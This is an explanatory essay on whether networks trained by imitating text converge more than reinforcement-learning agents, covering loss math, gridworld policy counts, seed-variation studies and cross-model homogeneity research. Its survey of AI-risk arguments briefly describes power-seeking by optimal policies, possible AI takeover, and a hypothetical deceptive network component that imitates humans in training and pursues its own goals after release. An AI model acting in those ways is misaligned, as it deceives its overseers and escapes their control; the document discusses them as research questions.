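# Shared training data versus many reward-optimal policies as sources of convergence among neural networks

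## Copying one distribution versus earning a reward in many ways

Neural networks that learn to predict human-written text tend to behave alike, even when separate teams train them. One explanation is that they all fit the statistics of what people have written. Another common kind of training scores the results of what a network does and strengthens whatever behavior scored well. This training provides no such shared target, and quite different behaviors may earn the same top score. If shared text explains why text-trained networks are similar, their similarity is poor evidence about systems that learn mainly from scored outcomes.

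This point is relevant to an old dispute about how varied artificial minds could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, answers that large models learn similar features from their data, across training runs and even across tasks. Whether that answer applies to future systems depends on why current models learn similar features.

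### Two ways to train the same network

A neural network computes its outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to improve a numerical objective. Each run starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Separately trained networks becoming alike is usually called convergence, and comparing two runs that differ only in their seed is the cleanest test of it.

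A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Imitation pretraining uses text that people wrote, and each step raises the probability the model gives to the token that came next. Sampling tokens from these probabilities produces new text, so a model that predicts people's writing well also writes like them.

In outcome-driven reinforcement learning, the network acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes whatever behavior led to high scores more likely. When the scorer is a program that checks whether an answer is correct, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The network learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is also a policy, with tokens as its actions, so a developer can pretrain it on text and then continue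 with reinforcement learning. The text-trained model that starts this later stage is called the reference policy, and developers commonly penalize drift away from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as agents under such a penalty.

### The single minimum of prediction

Take one context, and write $P(x)$ for the share of human continuations that begin with token $x$ and $Q(x)$ for the model's probability of that token. The loss on a token is $-\log Q(x)$, which is small if the model gave the token a high probability and grows without limit as that probability nears zero. The average of this loss over the text is the cross-entropy:

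$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$ splits it in two:

$$H(P,Q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(P)} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence } D(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The entropy depends only on the text, so changing the weights does not affect it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ lies from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss therefore has exactly one minimum, where $Q$ equals the human distribution $P$. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the same result in terms of compression. The cross-entropy is the average length of a message when the sender designs the code for $Q$ but the symbols come from $P$, and the best code is the one designed for $P$.

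Suppose one continuation follows a context 70% of the time and another follows 30% of the time. A model that gives the common continuation a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.611$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals the entropy of the data. A model that predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one that predicts 0.9 has a loss of 0.765, so its excess over the entropy is 0.154 nats, nearly twice the 0.082 for the model that predicts 0.5. If the model is instead rewarded with one point for guessing the continuation, the best policy is to name the common one every time. This earns 0.7 points on average, while a policy that reproduces the human proportions earns only 0.58. The same data therefore leads a model trained on prediction to copy the human proportions and a model trained on this reward to drop the less common continuation.

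No real model reaches the minimum loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which measured how loss falls as models grow, treats an exact match with the data as requiring infinite data, model size and computation. In the analysis of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), adding parameters and data shrinks the reducible part of the loss but leaves the entropy unchanged. It is also hard to tell how far a given model is from the minimum because, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, one cannot tell how much of the loss on a particular word is entropy and how much is excess without asking humans.

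Pinsker's inequality limits how much two models can differ even when each only approximately matches the human distribution. If a model's excess loss averages $\varepsilon$ nats per token, the probability it gives to any set of next tokens differs from the human probability by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, on average over contexts. Two such models can differ from each other by at most twice that. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that limit is about 0.14, regardless of how the two training runs started.

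A shared minimum makes networks' outputs alike, but similarity between their internal representations needs some further cause. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small KL divergence between their outputs and highly dissimilar representations.

### Fifteen hundred ways to cross a board

A reward also has a single optimum when one action is strictly best, as in the guessing game, but often no action is strictly best. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the mathematics of general agents, notes that the optimal policy is generally not unique, and that an agent with two equally good actions may also randomize between them.

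Even a three-by-three grid allows many policies. A walker starts in the top-left corner and can try to move up, down, left or right from each cell. If it moves into a wall, it stays in place. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the bottom-right corner in four moves, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy assigns one move to each of the eight cells other than the goal, so there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ such policies.

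The walker can reach the goal in four moves only by going right twice and down twice, which it can do in six orders. Each route passes through five cells, counting both corners, and misses four. What a policy does in the missed cells never affects the reward, so it can assign any of the four moves to each of them. That makes $6 \times 4^4 = 1{,}536$ reward-optimal policies, meaning policies that earn the highest expected reward obtainable in the training situations. A walker placed in a cell that its route misses may head for the goal, turn back, or push against the wall forever. Such a cell is off-distribution for that walker, meaning a situation that never or almost never occurs in training.

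Suppose instead that training starts the walker from every cell and requires a shortest route each time. In the last row and the last column, only one move is right. The other four cells allow two moves, right or down, so $2^4 = 16$ policies remain. The 2016 thesis defines a corresponding distinction. Its strict notion of optimality requires the best attainable value after every possible history, while a policy that is optimal only from the start is guaranteed to act optimally only in situations it can itself reach. Slightly suboptimal policies lack even that guarantee, and real training produces policies of this kind.

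Wider coverage thus cuts the set by a factor of 96, leaving sixteen policies. These differ in cells that training visits all the time, because moving right and moving down are equally good there. The reward therefore leaves choices open even on the training distribution. One optimal policy goes right, right, down, down and another goes down, down, right, right. Both earn full reward, but their paths share only the start and end corners. The bound on text models has no analogue for these policies.

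Coordination tasks reveal this leftover freedom. For example, two walkers might score only if they cross by the same route. Partners who trained together have settled on one route, so their self-play score, the score an agent earns with its training partner, is perfect. A cross-play score comes from pairing walkers from separate training runs. If every run is equally likely to settle on any of the six routes, separately trained walkers match one time in six.

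Counting the optimal policies shows how many outcomes a reward allows, but the training process determines which one a model reaches. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* examines two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward but differ in something that doesn't affect it. Under a simple learning rule, each step strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage over the current average, multiplied by the probability of sampling it. The two ways have equal advantages, so the one the model is already more likely to sample is strengthened more, and its lead grows as long as some attempts still fail. Runs therefore end up together if they start with the same leaning and drift apart if they start with opposite ones. When they agree, it is because of their starting point, since the reward would have allowed either outcome.

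Having several good policies also matters in practice, beyond toy boards. In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) observe that standard methods aim to master one way of solving a task, although several near-optimal ones may exist. Their method searches for policies with different trajectories so that an expert can review the alternatives, and they tested it on benchmarks and a healthcare task. *CAMEO* (2022), which samples many optimal policies for one task, borrows a textbook example in which a walker must get past a cliff. One learning algorithm learns the quick path along the edge, and another learns a longer, safer path. The textbook's scoring deducts a point for every step, so the two paths are not exactly tied, but they would be if the score depended only on whether the walker arrived.

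### Where the text runs out

Imitation has the same gap. The training loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so it doesn't constrain a model's output in contexts that have zero probability. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) illustrates this with an artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. Models with perfect test loss complete a legal prompt such as "aa" identically. They may differ on a prompt that the grammar forbids, and whether a completion still obeys part of the grammar depends on the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm. Perfect loss determines the whole function only if every finite prefix has nonzero probability.

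Imitation and reward can be compared on the same board. Suppose a network imitates a demonstrator who always takes the same route. The demonstration determines the move in four cells, but the network can make any of four moves in each of the other four, so $4^4 = 256$ deterministic policies imitate perfectly. If the demonstrator instead shows one fixed move in every cell, only one policy does.

| Situations that training covers | Policies optimal under the reward | Policies optimal under imitation |
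|---|---|---|
| One starting corner | 1,536 | 256 |
| Every cell | 16 | 1 |

In this example, widening coverage reduces the count more than changing the objective does. Wider coverage divides the count by 96 under the reward and by 256 under imitation, whereas switching from reward to imitation divides it by 6 with narrow coverage and by 16 with wide coverage. A demonstrator who always starts at the corner but mixes all six routes still passes through every cell, so an imitator must match the demonstrator's proportions everywhere, while under the reward the six routes still tie. A corpus with millions of authors resembles that demonstrator, and this variety is part of what sets human text apart. The two kinds of training therefore differ in degree, and the difference would shrink if the corpus were narrow or if the reward came from a very wide range of tasks with few ties.

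### The argument in steps

1. The loss in imitation pretraining is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal those of the human text, in every context that occurs in that text.
2. Networks that come close to this minimum come close to one another in those contexts, whatever their seeds.
3. A reward function usually has many optimal policies. They can differ off-distribution and, where actions tie, in training situations as well.
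4. The reward does not select among these policies. Starting weights, luck in exploration and the training algorithm do, and these may or may not agree between runs.
5. Shared text is therefore enough to explain why pretrained networks behave alike, and outcome-driven training lacks that cause.
6. An effect that has a sufficient cause in one setting is weak evidence about a setting where the cause is absent. So convergence under pretraining is weak evidence about convergence under outcome-driven training.

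The final step compares likelihoods. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to neural networks having some general tendency to converge under any kind of training. Text-trained models will certainly be alike if that tendency exists, but shared text might make them alike with a probability of, say, 95% even if it does not. Observing that they are alike then raises the 50% to about 51%. The observation would count for more if the person were less confident that shared text alone could make models alike. The argument also does not predict that outcome-trained systems will diverge, since under step 4 the architecture and training algorithm could favor the same policy in every run.

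The thesis of instrumental convergence counts against this. It holds that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping options open. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalizes this tendency for optimal policies. If so, systems trained on outcomes may become alike in the behavior with the most serious consequences, though that behavior need not be humanlike.

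### Who holds what

A commenter under *Varieties of Doom* makes the argument briefly. The commenter writes that reinforcement learning trains a network on its own randomly sampled attempts, is more self-reinforcing, and "doesn't have quite the same convergence properties" as pretraining on a giant dataset. As more of the computation goes to reinforcement learning, we should therefore be less confident that the convergence found in language models will extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The commenter stresses that reinforcement learning gets stuck in local maxima, which are policies that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. This reason differs slightly from the one from the board, because local maxima would lead separate runs to different policies even if the reward had only one optimal policy.

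The comment describes a real shift. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the scaling up of pretraining to 2018–2023 and describes a massive shift since then toward training pretrained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. However, the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning is an imperfect measure of its influence, because much of that computation generates attempts and results in relatively few changes to the weights.

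Another comment in the thread relays a claim by the X user roon, who discusses OpenAI's models. He says that repeating reinforcement learning on the same dataset with a new seed produces a "slightly different personality", and that OpenAI finds this drift hard to control. This is a secondhand anecdote without measurements, and a "slightly" different personality is about as consistent with strong convergence as with weak convergence.

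In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that shared data and similar learning processes limit the range of minds people are likely to build soon. First, few learning processes work well, and those that do combine a lot of prediction with relatively little reinforcement learning. Second, few datasets are large enough, and most of them consist of human text, chiefly from the web archive Common Crawl, which makes the resulting systems more like one another and more like people. His conclusion depends on the balance between prediction and reinforcement learning in 2023. If a system used far more reinforcement learning, shared data would do much less to make it resemble others, but any effect of a shared learning process would remain.

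In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) separates the two sources of ability more sharply. He argues that random actions accomplish nothing impressive, so a capable system must find good actions somehow, and that only two methods work in practice. The first is to imitate skilled humans. The second, which he calls consequentialism, is to have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfill them, which is mainly what reinforcement-learning agents and planning algorithms do. He attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation, and grants that imitators are not ruthless by default because the humans they imitate are not.

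In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guesses, as an illustration, that a model might produce a correct proof of some hard theorem with probability $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after RLVR. In logarithms, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%, a little under the 99% in his rule of thumb. These bits measure ability, but convergence depends on which of several acceptable behaviors a model settles into, and the remaining eight bits are enough to single out one possibility in about 300. Byrnes also says that the rule may stop holding if RLVR grows enough.

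Byrnes accepts that the good behavior of today's language models tells us little about agents that learn from reward. By default he expects all such agents to be ruthless, so he sides with instrumental convergence on the trait that worries him most. A commenter under the 2026 essay objects that agents built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement learning makes them more consequentialist. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box and have to invent new sciences. He argues that something must select which new ideas to keep, that this selection must be based on outcomes, and that over the centuries it would reduce the influence of pretraining to nothing. The experiment describes a limit that he doubts language models could ever reach, and it does not settle how much of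 the human starting point survives a few months of RLVR.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) distinguish imitators from reward-seekers to find out which algorithms could cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of one. They worry far more about reinforcement-learning agents and other long-term planners, because developers train these "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

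The zero-probability gap matters to this argument because no text records what a person did with total control over humanity, so the loss does not determine what an imitator would do with that control. But a takeover would have to begin in more ordinary situations, and many texts record what people did in those.

Two of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter rebut hold that a network could fit human data and still act differently from a human in other contexts. David Krueger suggested that "pursue this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "pursue it as a human would", so an imitator could learn the optimal version and apply it in similar contexts. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to model its whole dataset, and that a model that is human in most contexts and optimal in a few would be a cumbersome fit. In the other objection, which they adapt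 from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a goal-directed part of the network imitates people during training and pursues its own ends after release, so its training loss equals that of an honest imitator. They reply that such a part would do nothing during training except approve the imitation, which a constant could do just as well, so training would gradually remove it, though they add that this argument is not conclusive. Both replies depend on which solutions training algorithms favor when several have equal loss. Training on a reward has such biases too, and they could make networks alike even where the reward allows them to differ.

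## Language models trained on the same text from different random seeds

The second step of the argument is that networks near the minimum of the prediction loss are near one another. Real models stop short of that minimum, so researchers have to measure how similar they become by comparing runs that differ only in their seed. Repeating a large training run is expensive, and the most detailed evidence comes from models with fewer than half a billion weights.

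### How far apart two seeds are

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this directly. They take two models from separate runs, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and give both the same context $c$. Convergence in that context is the negative expected KL divergence between their next-token distributions:

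$$\operatorname{conv}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[-D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right].$$

The value is zero if the two models always agree and becomes more negative the more they differ. Averaging it over many contexts gives the expected convergence.

Earlier work compared models by correlating their outputs, which can be misleading. If two models both predicted from word frequencies alone, but one had more sharply peaked probabilities, their outputs would correlate almost perfectly even though their distributions differed. Two untrained models would show almost no correlation, even though both spread their probability nearly evenly over all tokens.

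Fehlauer and colleagues took their models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a suite built to study the effects of the random seed. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All runs use the same code, settings and corpus, the Pile, which holds 300 billion tokens of English documents. The software shuffles the documents differently for each seed before packing them into training sequences, so the sequences differ between runs even though the documents are the same. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five of the ten runs at each size on 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile, at checkpoints from the start of training to step 128,000 of 143,000.

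### Four phases

If fitting the data simply pulled models together, the seeds would become steadily more alike. They did not.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Overall word frequencies, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Predictions that begin to depend on context |
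| 2,000 onward | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Predictions that use context increasingly well |

Each step processes about two million tokens, so the first three phases are over after roughly 4 billion of the 300 billion tokens.

In the third phase, the models move away from one another even though the loss keeps falling and each model gets closer to the human distribution. To see how this can happen, suppose half of all contexts are of type A, where the next token is always $x$, and half are of type B, where it is always $y$. Two models that have learned only word frequencies give each token a probability of 0.5 everywhere, so they make identical predictions and both have a loss of 0.693 nats. The first model then learns to give $x$ a probability of 0.9 in type A contexts, while the second learns to give $y$ a probability of 0.9 in type B contexts. Each model's loss drops to 0.399,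 but the average KL divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44. Once each has also learned the other type, the loss is 0.105 and the divergence is back to 0.

Pinsker's inequality allows this temporary divergence because its upper bound on the difference between two models falls only as their loss approaches the entropy. In the example, the bound on the difference in probability is 0.89 in the middle stage and 0.46 in the last, while the actual difference goes from 0 in the first stage to 0.4 in the middle and back to 0 in the last. Models that share a crude strategy start far below the bound, so they can diverge even as it falls. The argument therefore requires models that are close to the minimum loss, and steady improvement is not enough.

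In the last phase, larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest mostly level off and finish about as far apart as they began. The smallest models agreed at the start because their predictions were all nearly uniform, but by the end they have learned to make definite predictions that partly conflict. Fehlauer and colleagues note that reconvergence begins when induction heads (parts of a network that let it continue patterns from earlier in the text) form, and they suggest that these may stabilize training. The only evidence for this is that the two coincide. They also warn that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises during the early steps and may have influenced the early phases.

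The largest models probably look less alike in the convergence study than they normally are, because one of the five runs at that size is an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues identify two outliers among the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, whose loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped. The convergence study includes seed 3, which is in four of the ten pairs at that size.

Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases outside the Pile, on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical one. They also found that one family of models that fill in missing words diverged sharply and then slowly reconverged, although the available checkpoints skip the first 20,000 steps.

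Models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on multiple-choice answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the seed-0 run using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, possibly because all the models were still choosing the same wrong default answer, then settled near 0.5 from step 10,000 until the end of training. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option about five times in eight. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, so models with similar scores still gave many different answers. Some of this disagreement may come from guessing, since models this small do no better than chance on several of the tests.

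### Where the data are thin

The average over all contexts also hides large differences between words. The seeds stay fairly close through the third phase when the next token is common, but when it is rare they diverge until they are less alike at the end of training than at initialization. They end up more alike on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. At 410 million weights, the seeds finish no more alike than they started, or less so, on all three kinds of noun in the analysis, but they generally become more alike on verbs.

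Function words are also common, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size together. Frequency remained a significant factor. The difficulty of a prediction seems to matter less, except that agreement is strong for tokens the finished model predicts with near certainty. Agreement is roughly the same for tokens with a surprisal (the negative log of their probability) of one bit as for those with eight. In a list of sample tokens, the divergence is 0.013 before the word fragment "ptions", which the preceding letters almost determine. It is about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the range and 2.87 before the fragment "LEY".

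These results weaken the argument's premise but support its explanation. Text-trained models approach agreement only as they grow and as the data become denser, and a 14-million-weight model is far from it. An average over ordinary text also overstates how alike two models are in unusual contexts, because common tokens dominate the average. However, the dependence on frequency is what one would expect if shared data cause the similarity. A general tendency for networks to settle on the same solution, whatever they learn from, would make it harder to explain why they agree about "the" and disagree about rare nouns. This evidence is not conclusive, because such a tendency might also need many examples to appear.

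*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026), a study of where models direct their attention within a text, shows a similar pattern inside networks. Agreement between models that split text into tokens in the same way as the Pythia models is 0.83 on real documents, 0.72 when the words are in random order, and 0.60 on random tokens. Only the direction of this result is informative here, because the measure concerns internal processing, the models differ in more than their seeds, and the scrambled texts cover fewer characters.

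### Larger models

The convergence study covers models with up to 410 million parameters, trained on one English corpus. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare larger models across seeds, but they use different measures.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed. Each model continued the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages, and a classifier trained on the resulting texts identified which model had written a given text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. When the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied, its accuracy was 39.9%. The same method identified the source among six public seven-billion-parameter models, trained on different data, 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Those six models also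 differ in architecture and training settings, so not all of the gap is due to data.

Suzuki and colleagues then continued training to a trillion tokens and found that the models became harder to tell apart, whether they differed only in data order or only in starting weights. The same slow reconvergence therefore appears at a larger scale and in the text the models write. The remaining differences seem to be mostly in word frequencies, because a classifier that only counts tokens did almost as well (44.5%) as one given whole passages. Such differences would rarely matter to a user. Some trace of the starting weights may never disappear, however, since *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a network's random starting weights already bias it toward certain tokens and that these biases remain detectable throughout training.

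Models can have similar summary scores and still make different predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had almost the same loss, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Combining their predictions still reduced the loss, which could not have happened if the predictions were identical. The models were trained on only 200 million tokens, and the frequency results suggest that models trained on so little text would disagree.

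Studies differ on how much benchmark scores vary between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with three billion weights trained from three seeds. Their average task scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but their scores on the grammar test BLiMP ranged over 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger differences between seeds in eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly even when the order of the data was fixed, while the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text was relatively stable. This roughly fits the argument, since the training loss controls prediction, and a benchmark may depend on contexts that are rare in the corpus.

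These larger studies compare scores or generated text rather than the KL divergence between models' probabilities, so they give indirect evidence that agreement keeps rising with size beyond 410 million weights.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, studied how models can behave outside their training distribution. They took BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on labeled examples) 100 times on a dataset called MNLI. For each pair of sentences in MNLI, the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

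The 100 networks behaved very similarly on new examples of the same kind. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 networks correctly labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples, and all 100 mislabeled another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on ordinary examples but fails on a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the networks on pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped. It ranged from 5% to 55% on all the pairs that this shortcut gets wrong, excluding those where the second sentence appears intact inside the first.

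The networks learned to predict the labels in a dataset, without reward, and could fit those labels by relying on either grammar or shared words. Similarly, the walker who imitates a single route may do anything in the cells that the route misses. Networks can therefore diverge off-distribution without reward, and these did so despite sharing a pretrained starting point. According to the argument, reward adds freedom in situations that training does cover, where these 100 networks mostly agreed.

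The networks did not always differ on unfamiliar sentences, though. Their results were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories in HANS. When the first sentence of a pair was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the second wrongly reversed who did what to whom, none of the 100 networks scored above 4%. Training had not determined the right answer for these sentences, but something the networks shared, such as their pretrained weights or the biases of the learning algorithm, led them all to make the same mistake.

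McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to many local minima that fit the training data equally well, so that small chance differences determine which minimum a network reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this explanation. They grouped the 100 networks by whether a path of low loss connects their weights, and the groups essentially matched those formed by whether the networks used grammar or the word-overlap shortcut.

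The experiment varied very little, and the researchers conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would increase the spread. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to test this by pretraining BERT from 25 different seeds and fine-tuning each version five times. The table shows how often two fine-tuned networks gave the same answer.

| Test | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
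|---|---|---|
| New MNLI examples | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs that defeat the shortcuts | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pretraining seed raised disagreement from 6.4% to 9.9% on familiar examples and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the unfamiliar examples from HANS. Sellam and colleagues emphasize that the increase is larger on HANS, at 6.4 percentage points against 3.5, but proportionally, disagreement rose by about 55% in both cases. The pretraining seed thus seems to multiply existing disagreement, which is higher on unfamiliar sentences. Accuracy on these HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

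McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways to make networks generalize more consistently. Developers could use training sets that represent more kinds of sentences, which corresponds to starting the walker from more cells, or they could use networks with stronger built-in biases, so that fewer solutions are equally attractive. McCoy and colleagues also contrast the networks with people, who arrive at similar grammars although they hear quite different sentences as children, and suggest that less variable networks might come closer to human performance. If people agree because they learn in similar ways, a shared learning process can produce agreement even when the data differ, and systems trained on reward could also share such a process.

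## Language models from different companies answering the same prompts

The seed studies compared runs that shared an architecture and a corpus, so they cannot show whether models remain similar when both change. Commercial language models allow a rougher test. Their developers choose their own architectures, training text and fine-tuning methods, although much of the text comes from the same web. If these models still agree, shared text is one possible reason among several.

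### Seventy models and a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared more than 70 models on questions that have no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 such questions from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. They measured the similarity between two answers with an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts.

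When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, their answers seemed to form only two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

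Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time example with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Some answers used several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They also reanalyzed 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The second cluster was therefore largely an artifact of the plot, but the models did agree on rivers. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

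### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Interpreting a similarity score requires knowing what score to expect from answers that have nothing special in common. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers from their whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they warn that this only illustrates the scale. Random pairs mostly answer different questions, whereas two metaphors about time share a subject, a format and some vocabulary even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

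Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs passed 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The least similar models in Jiang and colleagues' study averaged 0.71, about the same as a typical pair of different ideas. Some convergence remains after accounting for this baseline, because the same-prompt pairs in that study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

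Neither of these baselines shows how much people would agree if they answered the same prompts. The shared-text explanation predicts that models will agree as often as people do, so testing it requires this comparison. If half of all people would compare time to a river, two people would both do so a quarter of the time, and so would two perfect imitators. Agreement above the human level needs some further cause. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of the models' answers but no answers written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, and they leave open whether one exists.

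### Models compared with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with answers volunteers had already given to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Each prompt had about three human answers. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The other eight all involved very small models that often wrote incoherent text outside English.

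The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Shortening every answer to 500 characters barely changed how much one model repeated itself, but Davey and colleagues did not report the same check for pairs of different models. Basque was the only language in which people agreed more than models did. If shared text causes convergence, models should agree only weakly in a language with little text on the web, but small models also produced incoherent text in Basque, which could also explain the weak agreement.

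*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a simpler method, counting exact matches between one-word answers without using embeddings. It gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

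For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates who had listed examples for a psychology study published in 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students named an oak first, so two students chosen at random would both say "oak" about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for two answers drawn from the models' pool.

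The models also often agree on an answer that isn't the most common human one. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the models and the students had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories with complete human data. The students were a narrow group, and they were listing as many examples as they could, so their first answers may differ from what people write online. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, but it was the answer in only two of 820 model responses. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given.

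Parikh also tested whether the models just repeat common words. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the word used most often in writing among the answers given. If models picked among those words in proportion to their frequency in writing, the most common answer would make up 12% of answers instead of the observed 63%. This rules out only a crude version of the shared-text explanation, because how often people write "potato" is a poor guide to how often they say it when asked to name a vegetable.

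### Similar ideas in different words

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared the difference between models with the variation within each one. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 prompts and measured the distance between answers in 25 ways. For each measure, $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the same average for two different models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random pairs from the whole pool. Their normalized similarity is

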